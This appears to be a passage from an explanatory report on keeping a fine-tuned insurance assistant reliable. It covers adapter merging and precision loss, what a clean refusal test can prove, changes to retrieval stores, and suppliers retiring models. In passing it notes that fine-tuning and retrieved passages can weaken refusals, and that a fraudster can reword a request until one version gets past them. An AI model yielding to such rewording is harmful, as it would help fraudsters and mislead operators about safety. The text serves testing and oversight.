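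Every combination of model and dataset ended up clearly more harmful than its base model, so the overall effect was not due to chance. The content of the data seems to have mattered more than the mechanics of training. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less, and after one pass over the Dolly questions it was below the base model's level. The insurer could run the same comparison to find out whether its call-centre answers or the training itself weakens the assistant's refusals.

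Retraining the assistant without Mrs Hall's file also produces a new model, so the insurer can't assume the old test results still apply, even if her file was one of thousands.

### An adapter trained at one precision and served at another

QLoRA also introduces a systematic mismatch. Its adapter is trained to correct weights rounded to 4 bits, so attaching it to the original 16-bit model produces a slightly different system from the one the insurer trained.

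Merging an adapter into the base model adds more rounding error. Near 0.05, BF16 values are about 0.00024 apart. Adding a correction of 0.00005 to a weight of this size has no effect, because the sum rounds back to the old value. A correction of 0.0002 becomes 0.00024.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss on Nemotron-3.5, an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. They wanted to change how the model acts without disturbing its other abilities, so their corrections were tiny, with a median size of 1.5% of one rounding step. The table shows how much of the update's overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) was left after a merge.

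| Weights that the adapter changed | Share of the update left in the BF16 model | Share left in Nvidia's compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 12% (stored in 8 bits) |
| Mamba layers, an alternative to attention | 32% | 8% (stored in 8 bits) |
| Shared experts, used for every token | 37% | 0% (stored in 4 bits) |
| All of these | 34% | 7% |

A correction survives if it is large compared with the local rounding step, regardless of how much it matters for the task. The stored change therefore differed from the trained one in direction, not only in size, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.26 in the BF16 model. An adapter trained in the ordinary way lost most of its gain on programming tests after the researchers merged it.

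Their remedy is to round the merged weights at every training step, so that the program trains the same weights the operator will release. The BF16 model trained this way scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step computer tasks, compared with 60.7 for the base model. The researchers work for Abacus.AI, which publishes the trained model. Merging would lose less of the update from an adapter that makes larger changes. In the researchers' own run, it kept 7% of the update after five training steps and 38% after 158.

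Merging can do even more damage when the base was already in 4 bits during training. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, a task much like the insurer's. Merging the adapter and rounding the result back to 4 bits cut its accuracy from 93.0% to 55.6%. The base weights already had values that the 4-bit format can store exactly, so rounding the merged weights to the closest storable values tends to restore the old weights and erase the effect of training.

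Two other ways of merging avoided the loss. Training with rounding at every step, as Sandha and colleagues did, lowered scores by at most 0.2 points. Li and colleagues propose training only the scale of each block of weights and leaving the 4-bit codes unchanged, so that merging requires no further rounding. *QA-LoRA* (2023) similarly merged the adapter exactly by adjusting an offset stored with each group of weights, but the 4-bit formats in the newer study have no such offset.

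The insurer's simplest choice is to keep the adapter separate and run it on the same 4-bit base it was trained with. In a single measurement by Li and colleagues at the cloud company Crusoe, this made text generation 24% slower than with a merged model. An operator who needs one file can follow advice quoted in *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, a thread on a forum run by the software company Hugging Face, and convert the 4-bit base to higher precision before merging. Keeping the merged model at 16 bits loses the memory saving, and compressing it again brings back the rounding. The separate adapter scored 93.0% and the merged model 55.6%, so a team that tested only the adapter would have overstated the merged model's score.

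### What a clean test can promise

The insurer puts 1,000 improper requests to the finished assistant, and it refuses all of them. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

The insurer can put the failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If customers send 20,000 such requests a year, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 60 failures. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

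Asking 100 questions ten times each doesn't give 1,000 independent trials. If the assistant nearly always treats a question the same way, the repeats add little, and the limit is closer to 3 divided by 100, or 3%. The insurer needs repeats to measure how much the answers vary and new questions to measure how widely a refusal applies.

Grading mistakes loosen the limit further. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that automatic judges can misread unusual answers. If a judge misses one in five harmful answers, 1,000 trials with no harmful answers detected give a limit of 0.37% instead of 0.30%.

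The limit also applies only to the system tested and to requests like those in the test. It doesn't apply to a fraudster who rewords a request until one version works, because those attempts aren't a random sample of such requests. A clean result for the model alone doesn't cover the model with retrieval, because retrieved passages can weaken its refusals.

The insurer should test the old and new versions on the same questions and look at the answers that changed. Say the old version gets 960 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 940. With different questions for each version, a difference of 20 could be chance. With the same questions, the insurer might find that 35 answers got worse and 15 got better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so it is good evidence that the new version is worse.

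### Changes after release

An edit to the store can make earlier test results out of date, but the insurer doesn't have to repeat every test. It can rerun only the search step on its saved test questions, which takes little compute, and compare the passages with the ones from last time. If the passages and their order are the same, the model gets the same input as before, so only chance can change its answer. Someone should check the new answer if either has changed.

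This shortcut doesn't work if the insurer replaces the embedding model. The new model assigns different numbers to every text, so the insurer has to process the whole store again, and any question may retrieve different passages. Live web search makes testing even harder, because other people edit the pages and the search company can change its ranking. The insurer can save the pages behind each answer to help explain mistakes later, but this doesn't help it predict new ones.

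Adding passages to a store can also make answers to old questions worse, even if nobody edits the relevant pages. As an invented example, suppose that for a question about burst pipes, one in 5,000 unrelated passages scores higher than the right one. In a store of 10,000 passages, about two will rank above it, and a search that returns the top five will still find it. In a store of 50,000 similar passages, about ten will rank above it, so it won't reach the model. Real stores don't grow this evenly, and a thousand new travel documents may not affect questions about pipes. The insurer can measure the effect by tracking where the right passage ranks for each test question, and can treat a drop from first to fourth place as a warning before any answer goes wrong.

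Dated copies of the store let the insurer return to an earlier version and find out when an answer changed. But each copy taken before Mrs Hall's erasure request contains her file, so the insurer must remove it from those copies as well.

Customers' questions also change, and this affects a model with fixed weights as much as it affects a store. Suppose the assistant answers 97% of ordinary questions correctly and 80% of those about storm damage. In a normal month, one question in ten is about storm damage, and overall accuracy is 95.3%. After a bad storm, half the questions are about storm damage, and accuracy falls to 88.5%, although nobody has changed the system. If the insurer keeps separate scores for each subject, it can calculate this drop in advance.

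### Suppliers that change or retire models

An operator that rents a model depends on its supplier to keep the model the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. A company whose software moved automatically to the newer version could have seen its results change without having changed anything.

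Suppliers now commonly offer dated versions, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, so that customers can keep using the one they tested. This practice, called version pinning, works only until the supplier retires the version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version to follow on 23 October 2026.

OpenAI is also ending its self-serve fine-tuning service. The table shows OpenAI's timetable for the shutdown and the retirement dates of some models that customers had fine-tuned.

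| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start new training |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

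OpenAI's promise to keep tuned models running until it retires their base models is therefore of little use to many customers. A customer who trains a version of GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use it for about a week. OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require less. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice on the page.

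The replacements may not last long either. In a notice of 22 April 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano to customers who would lose their tuned GPT-4.1 nano in October. On 1 October it announced that it would shut down GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027. A customer who followed the advice would have to test and switch models twice within a year.

OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. It said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer customers therefore need fine-tuning. This is plausible for tone and format, which written instructions can often set, but less convincing for a classifier trained on thousands of examples, which are too many to put into every request. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, on OpenAI's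 forum, one customer wondered whether the company was trying to save money, which nobody outside OpenAI can easily check.

Other suppliers still offered fine-tuning in May 2026, according to Sawers, who names Google for Gemini through Vertex AI and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Sawers works for Tessl, which sells tools for the instruction-based approach OpenAI now recommends. A customer who moves to either service has to train and test again, and still depends on a supplier's timetable.

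With open weights, the insurer can keep a copy of the model that no supplier can change or retire. It has to pay for servers and staff, and it won't get the improvements in newer models unless it switches to one. Behaviour can still shift slightly when the insurer replaces its processors or updates its software, as the experiments by Yuan and colleagues showed, but the insurer decides when to make these changes and can test their effects first.

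Changing the base model takes more work with fine-tuning than with retrieval. An adapter for Llama 3.1 8B contains corrections to that model's weights, so the insurer can't attach it to a different model and has to train a new adapter. The insurer can reuse the training examples and test questions, so they are worth keeping outside any supplier's platform. OpenAI, for example, is due to shut down its testing tool and its store of reusable prompts on 30 November 2026.

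A document store works with almost any language model, but the insurer must still repeat its tests when it changes models, because the new model may follow documents less closely, decline more questions or reveal more of what it reads.

### Pinning versions and repeating tests

Each method has different parts for the operator to pin, and different events after which the old test results stop being a reliable guide.

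| Method | What to keep on file | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | The complete model, its training data, settings and seed | After every training run |
| LoRA | The adapter, the exact base model and the value of α | After training, merging or changing the base |
| QLoRA | The same, plus the 4-bit base and the software that rounds it | Also after any change of precision |
| Retrieval | Dated copies of the store, the embedding model, the search settings and the instructions | After an edit, for the questions it affects; after a new embedding model, for all of them |
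| A hosted model with any of these | The dated model name and copies of past answers | When the supplier changes the model or announces its retirement |

An insurer that combines an adapter with a store has to record both and should change only one at a time. If it releases a new adapter and a new policy page on the same day and the assistant starts giving the wrong excess, the insurer will have to test four combinations of old and new to find the cause.

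The insurer should also keep testing when it has changed nothing. Each month it could ask the system a fixed set of questions and have people grade a new random sample of real conversations. Suppose both normally score about 96%. If the fixed set stays at 96% and the real conversations drop to 88%, the customers' questions have probably changed. If both drop, something in the system has probably changed, and the insurer can compare its document store, software and model versions with those on file. When a policy changes, the insurer has to update the expected answers before the next test, or the test will mark the new correct answer, "400 pounds", as a mistake.
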